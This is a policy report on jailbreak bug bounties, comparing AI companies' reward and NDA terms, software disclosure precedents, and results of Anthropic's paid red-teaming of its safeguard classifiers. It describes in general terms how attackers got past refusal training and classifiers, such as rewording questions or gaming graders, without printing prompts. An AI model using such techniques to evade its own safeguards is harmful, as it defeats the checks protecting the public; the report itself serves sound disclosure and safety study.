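# Single-vendor bug bounties and multi-vendor intermediaries for AI jailbreak reports

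## What a jailbreak report is and who may need to know of it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop the models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, but people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Some of these people report what they find, and some developers pay for the reports through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who point out flaws. The largest rewards usually require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder to reveal the report or other details of the program without permission. Since one jailbreak can sometimes defeat several companies' models, an NDA between one finder and one company may affect people who never hear of the agreement.

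### What a jailbreak has to get past

Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an Anthropic post about one of its Claude models, distinguishes three grades. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something probably harmless that Anthropic blocks out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new technique for each one.

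Researchers need a cut-off to decide which jailbreaks count as universal. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden queries. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a technique that worked on nine queries would not have counted but would still have worried anyone responsible for the model.

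The best-protected systems have two layers of defense against jailbreaks. First, developers train the model to decline certain requests, but refusal is a learned behavior, and an unusual prompt can fail to trigger it. The second layer is a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. To succeed, a jailbreak has to get the model to answer without the classifier recognizing the exchange as dangerous.

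The second layer greatly reduces successful jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with only its built-in training, and 4.4% succeeded after the company added its first classifiers. Those classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes a similar approach, and the research paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) quotes it on a tiered system that begins with a quick check for biology. No company claims a complete defense. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that it suspected no provider could yet achieve perfect resistance.

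### One report and five parties

In a hypothetical case, a security researcher named Ines finds a universal jailbreak in a chatbot made by company A. Her technique gets past both the model's training and the classifier, and she reports it to A.

Ines is the finder and A is the vendor, in the terms used by FIRST, an international forum of security teams, in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). A can do more with the report than anyone else because it can reproduce the attack, train its classifier to catch it and search its logs for other people who have used it. A pays Ines, and her NDA requires her to keep quiet.

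Company B, which makes a competing model, is what FIRST calls a peer vendor. Ines may have seen her technique work on B's model, or she may never have tried it there. A jailbreak found on one model transfers if it also works on another. If hers transfers to B's model, B has the same problem as A and could take the same steps against it, but B does not know about the problem.

A fourth party, a small firm that sells homework help to schools, has built its product on B's model, which makes it a downstream vendor. The firm cannot retrain the model, but it could narrow the range of questions its product accepts, add its own filter or change supplier. It will do none of this until B tells it about the jailbreak, and B cannot do that until A or Ines tells B.

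The last group is the public. Most people can't fix a jailbreak, but some would be harmed if someone misused it, and regulators, journalists and buyers would like to know how well the companies' safeguards work. The public also includes people who would use the jailbreak, so any plan for public disclosure has to account for them.

### How software companies handle the same problem

Ordinary software has had versions of this problem for about thirty years. Many companies run single-vendor bounties, in which one developer pays for reports about its own products, often through a platform company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 firms that sell AI and found that 40% ran a bounty and 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws.

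The norm is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines the practice as giving the vendor "sufficient time", but people have argued for years about how much time is sufficient. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers worked for over a decade without setting deadlines for vendors, and that many fixes took more than six months while some flaws were never fixed. The team now allows 90 days. If the vendor ships a fix within that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, with a short grace period for vendors who are nearly ready.

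By July 2025, vendors had met Project Zero's deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. That figure has no control group and comes from the team whose policy it supports, but the contrast with the earlier decade still gives the policy some support. Project Zero's main argument for haste is rediscovery, which is when someone else, possibly an attacker, independently finds the same flaw. If only the finder and the vendor know of a flaw, the vendor can take its time. The team admits that it cannot be certain when an attacker already had a flaw it reported, but it believes this happens often enough to matter.

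Flaws that affect several vendors are harder to disclose safely. FIRST's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used in a great many products. FIRST warns that when one vendor publishes its fix, it can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products, so vendors do better to coordinate. For such cases it recommends a coordinator, a third party that helps finders and vendors reach one another. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, also allows for one in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. *Multiparty CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, says that coordinators will almost certainly miss some downstream vendor or leave the vendors who are ready waiting for the rest. Project Zero lists the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown as an exception to its deadline, at 216 days, but by default it refuses to share reports with third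 parties that a flaw affects, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Experienced people in software therefore disagree about whether to share a secret report more widely before publication, even when others are plainly at risk.

### The Zero Day Initiative

A finder can also sell a report to someone other than the vendor. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) is the best precedent for a multi-vendor intermediary, a body that receives reports about many developers' products and passes them on. According to ZDI's *Frequently asked questions*, the security company TippingPoint launched it in 2005, and Trend Micro, another security company, now runs it under its TrendAI brand. TechTarget contrasts ZDI with HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose clients are vendors. ZDI buys a report first and then takes it to the vendor, whether or not that vendor offers bounties.

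A researcher submits a flaw to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), whose staff reproduce it and make an offer. A researcher who accepts gives ZDI exclusive rights to the information, and ZDI sends the vendor a full technical account. Under ZDI's *Disclosure Policy*, the vendor has 120 days to respond with a fix, or 30 to 90 days if the flaw comes from an earlier patch that did not work. If the vendor misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, ZDI publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. It promises never to keep a purchased flaw quiet to suit a vendor that would rather not deal with it.

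The expense makes sense partly because Trend Micro's customers can receive protective filters as soon as ZDI notifies the vendor, which may be months before a patch exists. The company encrypts the filters and describes them so vaguely that customers cannot work out what the flaw is. A subscriber feed would go further by giving paying customers the vulnerability reports themselves before they are public. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, has applied the intermediary idea to AI models with a bounty program called 0DIN.

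Until August 2010, ZDI set no deadline and held each report until the vendor issued a patch. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010) reported ZDI's complaint that some vendors had grown too comfortable with this arrangement, and CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline* put the backlog at around 120 unfixed flaws, some of them three years old. ZDI then gave vendors six months. The episode shows the risk of exclusive purchases with no end date, although the parallel with Ines is imperfect. Company A has bought a report about its own product and has every reason to fix the flaw, but B has no chance to do so.

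### Why jailbreaks fit the practice badly

A deadline assumes that a problem can be fixed and that people can agree on when it has been. OpenAI writes in its security bounty rules that problems with a model's behavior "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In a June 2026 case, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The 99% figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report and may not hold for variations. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic acknowledges that some exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Project Zero's 30-day period starts when a fix is released, and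 for many jailbreaks that date would be hard to determine.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can change a classifier for every user at once, whereas a software vendor has to wait for customers to install the patch. Developers can't do this for models they have released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Working out who else has the problem is harder. A vendor that keeps an inventory of its components, as FIRST advises, can look up whether its product contains OpenSSL, but company B can't look up whether a jailbreak of company A's model also works on its own. The two models share no code, yet the same prompt may work on both, perhaps because they learned from much the same text and their developers taught them to refuse in similar ways. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* described such transfer in 2023,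 and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was still wondering about this class of attack in June 2026. Somebody has to try the technique on B's model to find out. Even then the answer may be partial, because the jailbreak could get past the model's training but be stopped by B's classifier, if B has one.

Publishing a jailbreak also carries a different risk from publishing a software flaw, because a jailbreak may be much closer to a finished tool. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the ground that its reports typically cover only one part of an attack, and that an attacker able to build the rest could have managed without them. Some jailbreaks, however, work on the first attempt with a single prompt, so anyone who can copy text can use them. This seems to me the strongest reason not to apply software's disclosure deadlines to jailbreaks unchanged. *Coordinated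 Flaw Disclosure for AI* found that existing disclosure mechanisms lacked precedent for flaws in AI models, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes coordination as particularly hard when one flaw affects several AI systems at once.

### From excluding jailbreaks to paying for them

The large bounty programs initially excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its program on Bugcrowd in April 2023, with rewards of $200 to $20,000. The program did not cover problems with the models themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). Its rules exclude jailbreaks and direct people to a separate form, for which there is no reward. Google (2023) also excluded jailbreaks that October and directed people to another channel.

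Google later gave its reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it. It is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters to a program that pays whoever reports first. And a model may have infinitely many of them. The point about sessions is sound when a user gets a chatbot to be rude, but it is much weaker when a user gets help with a weapon, because the victims are then people outside the session.

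The programs that did start paying concentrated on that second kind of user. In August 2024 Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards for universal jailbreaks, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and on cybersecurity. Rewards went up to $15,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"*, and only researchers Anthropic invited could take part, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round that offered up to $25,000. Paying only for universal jailbreaks also eases Google's difficulty with duplicates, since there should be far fewer universal jailbreaks to compare.

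Most of the industry had not followed by 2025. Piao and colleagues found 11 vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of those accepted reports of them. OpenAI still excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March 2026, but paid for some in private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk (OpenAI, 2026).

### Exposed, compared with what?

Company A has paid Ines, and she is keeping her technique confidential. Her silence harms Company B's customers only if the technique works on B's model, B has not already found it, B could have done something useful with a warning, and someone hostile finds the same technique or a copy leaks. People who think confidentiality is safe tend to doubt the last condition. Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense if rediscovery is rare,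 but Project Zero's experience with software suggests that it may not be. None of the scale's four measures covers whether a technique works on another company's model.

The alternatives to confidentiality also have drawbacks. If Ines published at once, she would warn B but also reveal the jailbreak to everyone else. She could tell B privately if A allowed it and someone at B would listen. An intermediary might tell B for her if it tested B's model and passed the report on promptly. Without A's money, she might never have looked for the jailbreak, and B would still not know about it. Which of these alternatives should we use to judge whether keeping a report confidential leaves other companies, their customers and the public more exposed?

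## What the labs' bounty terms pay for and forbid

The harm that silence about a jailbreak can do to others depends partly on what the finder has promised. In the hypothetical case, the researcher Ines signed an NDA with company A. Among real companies, Anthropic and OpenAI run standing programs that pay for universal jailbreaks, and both require an NDA. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, also run bounties, but these mostly exclude jailbreaks, and any disclosure rules the companies set are looser.

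### Anthropic's jailbreak program

The most detailed published terms are in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a page dated March 16. Anthropic pays up to $35,000, more than double its 2024 maximum, for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past its safeguard classifiers and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Only people accepted into the program see the questions. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set the payment according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it keeps sole discretion over what qualifies.

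Anyone may apply to Anthropic's bounty program. The company reviews applications as they arrive and admits people through HackerOne. Participants get free access to a version of Claude with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model, but may use it only for authorized testing.

Anthropic also wants to use the program to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to collect reports of jailbreaks already circulating in public in one channel. Since May 2025, it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and forums, if they concern biological threats (Anthropic, 2025).

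Every participant signs the NDA. Participants may say publicly that the program exists and that they take part in it. They may not reveal any jailbreak or vulnerability outside the program, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. The ban also covers the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other participants and anything else related to the program. The published terms give no end date for these duties.

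Participants agree that Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, for safety research, model development and related purposes, "without further obligation to Participant". The duty of confidentiality therefore binds only participants. Some of Anthropic's rights are ordinary, since a company that buys a report needs to show it to the people who will fix the problem and may want to publish what it learned.

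The company's separate public bounty for flaws in its code and infrastructure has quite different rules. In that policy, as of May 7, 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by e-mail, with no mention of payment. Researchers who find a security flaw must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else, but Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. It adds that they are free to report similar flaws in other organizations' services, and that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". People who submit reports also let Anthropic share the details with third parties where that helps to fix a flaw. The published terms of the jailbreak program contain neither the support for publication nor the freedom to report similar flaws elsewhere. (Anthropic opened a further program, for cyber jailbreaks, in 2026.)

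### OpenAI's biology challenges

OpenAI began with short contests. In July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks for the user. One prompt had to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical questions, starting from a fresh conversation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer that September and added that the prompt must not trigger the company's moderation. Applicants sent a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited people from a vetted list.

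For the next round, in April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the challenge to five questions, dropped the $10,000 prize and limited testing to the company's desktop coding app. According to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testing was to run from April 28 to July 27.

Before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a standing private program and raised the reward to $50,000. The earlier announcements reserved the top prize for the first success. The July announcement drops the word "first", so later finders may also be able to earn the full amount, although OpenAI does not promise this. After July 27 the program covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would tell the program's researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders may not always know which models people are being paid to attack. OpenAI still had the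 same terms on its website on October 29, 2026.

The 2025 and April 2026 announcements define the NDA as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers. The July 2026 announcement mentions only that accepted applicants will sign an NDA. OpenAI probably kept the same coverage. None of the four announcements explains what happens after OpenAI fixes a jailbreak, who can give permission to speak, or what the company may do with the material.

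Both companies attach an NDA to the reward, so nobody can tell from the prices how much of the $35,000 or $50,000 pays for the jailbreak and how much for the finder's silence. A bounty that paid for universal jailbreaks and let finders publish after a fix would be a useful comparison, but none of the other four companies offers one.

### Bounties that leave jailbreaks out

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. It pays for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks another user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for reports of agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions.

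OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for a flaw outside these categories if the flaw leads directly to harm for users and OpenAI could fix it in discrete steps. A serious jailbreak might meet the first condition but would be unlikely to meet the second, since OpenAI does not regard problems with a model's behavior as discrete bugs.

Google now has a separate reward program for its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the limit at $30,000 for outstanding reports. The program still excludes jailbreaks. Google told researchers that a reward program isn't the right format for problems with a model's content, and asked them to use the feedback tools inside its products. In an earlier post, Google announced plans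 to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to rate them and identify duplicates.

Google has the most relaxed disclosure rules of the six companies, with the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who want a reward must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw. After that, Google does not try to control what they publish, and it sometimes comments on their drafts.

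Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 for security flaws in Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and can pay more at its discretion. Problems with what the model says do not normally earn a reward, although people can report them through the same portal. In September 2025 Microsoft removed a category called model manipulation from its table of awards. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, which is the closest any of these programs comes to a rule for flaws that concern two AI companies.

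The general terms in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, require researchers to maintain confidentiality while Microsoft works on a fix, including in conference submissions and papers under review. Once the fix is out, researchers may describe their work in broad terms, and after 30 more days they may release detailed exploit code. Anyone who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty, so a researcher who followed Project Zero's 90-day rule could not collect one. A researcher who breaks confidentiality may have to return the money. Microsoft takes a permanent license to use, distribute and commercialize the reports but does not claim to own them.

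In its *Terms & conditions*, Meta asks finders for reasonable time to investigate and fix a flaw before they publish anything about it or share it with others. For language models, Meta wants reports of privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract a model's training data. Jailbreaks seem to be excluded, but this is an inference from that description, since Meta does not list them among its exclusions. Meta's highest listed payout, $300,000, is for other things, such as running code remotely on a user's phone.

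Meta pays for some flaws in other firms' apps that put its own users' data at risk, provided the other firm's policy allows the finder to share the details. The finder can collect a reward from both companies for the same flaw, and both learn of it. These are ordinary software flaws, but a similar arrangement for jailbreaks would also depend on the first firm's permission.

xAI directs reports of jailbreaks to the e-mail address of its safety team and reports of product security flaws to its bounty on HackerOne. It mentions no reward for the jailbreaks.

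| Program | Jailbreaks | Top reward | Who may join | What the finder may disclose | What the company may do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, jailbreak program | Universal ones on biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | That the program exists and that she takes part; anything else needs consent | Use, store, share and publish it indefinitely |
| Anthropic, security bounty | Excluded | No maximum in the policy | Public, outside sanctioned countries | The flaw, after written confirmation; similar flaws elsewhere, freely | Use it, and share it with third parties to fix flaws |
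| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal ones on biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Under earlier rounds' NDA, no prompts, completions, findings or communications | Not covered in the announcements |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded; rare exceptions possible | Not in the announcement | Public | Not covered in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement |
| Google, AI program | Excluded | $20,000, or up to $30,000 for outstanding reports | Public | Anything, after reasonable notice and time for a fix | Not covered in its posts |
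| Microsoft, Copilot | Content problems excluded | $30,000, more at its discretion | Public, from age 14, with exceptions | An outline after the fix, exploit details 30 days later | Use, distribute and commercialize it permanently |
| Meta | Not named; scope is privacy and security | $300,000, for flaws unrelated to jailbreaks | Public, from age 14, with exceptions | The report, after reasonable time for a fix | Publish it |
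| xAI | By e-mail, no reward mentioned | None mentioned for jailbreaks | Not covered in its contact file | Not covered in its contact file | Not covered in its contact file |

### When the jailbreak also works on a rival's model

Suppose company A is Anthropic, and Ines has joined its jailbreak program and reported her technique. She then finds that it also works on company B's model. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported a real example of a jailbreak working on two companies' models. Researchers at Mindgard, an AI security firm, said a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok.

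Anthropic's published terms do not forbid Ines from testing other companies' models. Whether she may test B's model depends on B's rules. But testing requires her to type the technique into B's system, and B may well keep a record of it. On a strict reading of Anthropic's disclosure clause, she has then already revealed a jailbreak outside the program. Anthropic probably did not intend this, but the clause contains no exception for it.

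The terms clearly require Ines to get Anthropic's express consent before she explains the technique to B, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem, because the ban includes resolved jailbreaks. The same clause forbids her to warn the homework firm that built its product on B's model or to sell the technique to an intermediary such as Mozilla's 0DIN.

A vaguer warning is harder to judge. Ines could tell B that its model answers questions about biological weapons and include some of the answers, without mentioning Claude or the technique. Anthropic's clause covers "any" jailbreaks, not only those that work on Claude, so read literally it forbids even this. A narrower reading seems more natural, because the NDA exists to protect the program's confidentiality and the behavior of B's model is not information about Anthropic's program.

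Even on the narrower reading, the warning might not help B much. B's engineers would want to know how Ines got the answers, and she couldn't tell them. She also couldn't use Anthropic's questions to show that the jailbreak is universal, since those are confidential too. She would have to write her own dangerous questions, which takes expertise and carries some risk. If she gave B her account name and the date of her test, B could perhaps find the prompts in its records, but Anthropic might reasonably regard that as disclosing the technique indirectly.

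Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organizations' services, but that promise is in its security bounty policy, which excludes jailbreaks. Ines might cite it because it sounds like a general principle, but a lawyer would probably tell her not to rely on it. It is unclear from the text whether Anthropic left the promise out of the jailbreak terms on purpose.

Only Anthropic can give consent. HackerOne hosts the program, but the terms do not let it release a participant from her duties, and B has no role in the decision. Anthropic has not published a procedure for requesting consent, a time limit for its answer or its criteria for deciding. Ines can ask, but Anthropic is free to refuse or not to reply.

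Anthropic itself could also warn B. Participants have agreed that it may share their data for safety research and "related purposes", which would plausibly cover such a warning, but nothing in the published terms requires one. Ines would have little ground for insisting, because Anthropic takes the data without further obligation to the participant. B would have even less, because it is not a party to the contract. A law or an agreement between the companies could create a duty to pass reports on.

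The result is much the same if company A is OpenAI. The terms of its first three rounds cover prompts, so Ines could not give B the prompt. They also cover findings, which arguably include the discovery that the prompt works on B's model. OpenAI could presumably release her from the NDA, as the party that benefits from one usually can.

Joining both programs would not solve the problem either. If Ines reported a technique to Anthropic and then submitted it to OpenAI's program, she would be revealing it outside the first program, and on a literal reading she would need Anthropic's consent. The clause would therefore obstruct a report that OpenAI would want to act on and be willing to pay for. She would also lose the chance of a second reward, which gives her a reason to sell first to whichever company pays more.

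For comparison, a researcher who reports a security flaw in Copilot must keep quiet until Microsoft fixes it and withhold the exploit details for another 30 days. Google and Meta ask for a reasonable time before disclosure. These restrictions can last a long time if the company is slow, but each eventually ends without a further decision by the company's lawyers.

This analysis relies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's published summaries of their NDAs, and the NDAs themselves may contain other terms. NDAs often exempt information that the signer already had or that later becomes public, and some expire after a few years. Neither company's summary mentions such exemptions. If Ines had tried her technique on B's model before joining Anthropic's program, for example, an exemption for prior knowledge might leave her free to tell B.

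### The reasons companies give

The companies explain their confidentiality rules only briefly. Anthropic says that the NDA protects the confidentiality of the program, which nearly restates the rule. It gives a fuller reason in its security policy, where it says that coordinating the timing of disclosure prevents harm to its services, its customers and "other parties". Microsoft says it puts protecting customers first and wants to withhold details that would make it easier to attack them. Google and Meta want time to fix flaws. OpenAI gives no reason in its four announcements of its biology challenges.

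Apart from Anthropic's remark about its jailbreak program, these reasons all concern the time before a fix and shortly after it, so they do not explain why a participant should stay silent about a jailbreak that the company has already resolved. Several explanations are plausible. The answers a universal jailbreak produces may be dangerous to publish. A description of how someone got past a classifier could help the next attacker, and test questions are less useful once people outside the program have seen them. A fix may also miss close variations of the technique. Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment, although none of them gives that reason.

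Most of these explanations are good reasons not to tell the public, but they apply less well to B's safety staff, who know how to handle dangerous material and have their own reasons to keep a jailbreak secret. The test questions are an exception, since Anthropic could reasonably refuse to share them with a competitor. Ines could leave them out and still give B a useful warning.

### What a survey of 264 vendors can show

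Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in paying for jailbreaks at all. Piao and colleagues measured how unusual this is by studying AI vendors' published policies. They first posted the study in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. Their sample was the 264 companies on product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, compiled for nine AI-related categories. For each company, they searched security contact files, the main bounty platforms and the web for a policy on reporting flaws, and collected 168 documents.

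The researchers divided each document by its headings into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and rules on disclosure. Forty-eight vendors explicitly mentioned flaws in AI, and the researchers coded 422 passages from those vendors' policies in more detail. To check the method, two of them separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also traced 205 changes in AI-related terms between 2018 and 2025.

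Three of the 11 vendors that mentioned jailbreaks (27%) accepted them. Model extraction, in which someone copies a company's model, was in scope in 9 of its 10 mentions, and prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14. Vendors seem more willing to pay when a flaw threatens their own property or another user's data. The numbers are small, and one vendor changing its policy would move the jailbreak figure by nine percentage points.

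Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems of all kinds. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said they could not reproduce such problems reliably. Only two argued that they couldn't patch them. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

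In the study, 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. The researchers identified these sections by their headings, so the figures show how often vendors address disclosure, but not how strict the confidentiality rules are or whether a finder may warn another company.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure private programs, which matters particularly for jailbreaks. They found ten vendors whose programs were open only to invited researchers and had no publicly visible scope. They placed OpenAI among the vendors that send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, which was a fair description of its public rules. But those rules left out OpenAI's first $25,000 biology challenge, which it had announced in July 2025, a month before the researchers' data on policy changes end.

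A published policy can also understate what a company does. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had patched some AI flaws even though its policy did not mention them. A policy also can't show how a company treats a finder who asks for permission to speak, or whether its safety staff quietly warn their counterparts at a rival.

Piao and colleagues recommend that a company building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell finders whose model it uses. That would help if a flaw in the homework firm's product came from B's model, but they make no similar recommendation for flaws shared by competitors. They also call for studies of bug hunters' experiences, which could show whether anyone has asked for permission to warn a rival and what answer they got.

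## What paid jailbreak searches have found and published

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak program may not discuss what they find, but Anthropic has published results from several of its challenges. It has been fairly open about how many people attacked Claude, how long they spent, what it paid them and how often they succeeded. It has shared much less about how the successful attacks worked, which a rival developer would need to know to try them on its own model.

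### The 2024 prototype test

Anthropic's first large challenge, the source of the 3,000-hour figure, ran for two months in 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes its design. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne and invited 405 people, including academics, newcomers and experienced red teamers (people who attack systems to test them). It counted 183 of them as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

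Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic told them how the model's defenses were arranged. For grading, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the ten forbidden questions and turned those answers into checklists of details. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. The reward, up to $15,000, depended on how many answers passed. For most of the program, Anthropic told participants which answers had passed and let them try once more.

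Participants sent in 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. One report seemed at first to be a complete success because an error in Anthropic's setup let the model keep writing briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer.

Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in total. It estimated their total hours from usage logs, calibrated against their own reports, at a mean of 4,720 with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That is about $20 an hour, so the test measured what a large group would do for fairly modest average pay and a small chance of a big prize.

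The absence of a universal jailbreak is less impressive because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which would make it hard to sell. However, the best reports may make attackers' results look better than they were. Anthropic found that these attackers mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by eliciting very long answers that scored points for their length.

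### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried. The company based its main figures on the 339 who got past at least one question. Together they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

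Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one winner's jailbreak to be universal and another's to be borderline, because its finder had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

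Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says these winners each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. After getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in less than three more hours.

Two features of the demonstration made it easier to break than a real product. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out whether they were detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could have investigated users who kept setting them off.

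Anthropic argues that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. The winning answers scored lower than the unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, for example 6.0 against 9.6 on the sixth. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the winning answers may have scored lower only because participants stopped improving them.

### Later tests of Claude

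By May 2025 Anthropic had a standing bounty that paid $1,500 to $26,000. Its safeguards report, a redacted version of an internal document, states that the bounty and other red teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that the company could fix all of them. The report doesn't describe the jailbreaks or specify how many there were.

The safeguards report includes a trial of how much one jailbreak would help a novice. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial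 could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally weak.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic reported paid attacks on four successive safeguard systems. Participants again faced eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

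| Safeguard system | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None with detail similar to an unguarded model's | 33 hours on average for the five |
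| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

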